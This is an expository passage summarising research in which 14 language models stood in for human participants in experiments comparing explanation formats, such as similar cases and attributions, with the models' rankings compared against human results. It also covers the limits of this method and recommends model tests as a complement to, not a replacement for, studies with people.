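Varying one feature of an explanation at a time takes many participants, and doctors are hard to recruit. Kenny and colleagues had 14 language models repeat both the EXMOS task and Chen and colleagues' experiment. In the second, each model judged incomes on its own, with attributions, and with two similar cases. They then compared each model's ranking of the three conditions with the human ranking, in which similar cases came first, working alone second and attributions last.

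All 14 rankings correlated positively with the human one, and for eight models the agreement was clearly better than chance. Only four models reproduced the exact order, but this matters little because people had scored 61.1% alone and 60.6% with attributions, a difference too small to be meaningful with 13 participants. The important part of the ranking is that similar cases came first.

The professions task worked less well because the language models were already so accurate without help that an explanation could add little. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main analysis. An experiment with people would have the same problem if the experts rarely needed advice.

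The language models also received the attributions as numbers in a text, with no coloured bars or highlighted words. Testing them could therefore show how useful the information was, but not whether highlights discourage people from reading or whether boxes help radiologists by directing their eyes to the right place.

Language models' rankings are fairly stable after 100 runs, which reproduced on average 93% of the comparisons obtained with all the data. But a stable ranking may still differ from the human one, so Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to complement tests with people, not to replace them. They expect the rankings to be most reliable for explanations that differ greatly in kind and have large effects on people. The experiment that doctors need is harder for language models because it would compare two nearly identical displays of the same patients. Average agreement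 with the human ranking was also lower for EXMOS (0.57), whose participants were health workers, than for the income task (0.67).
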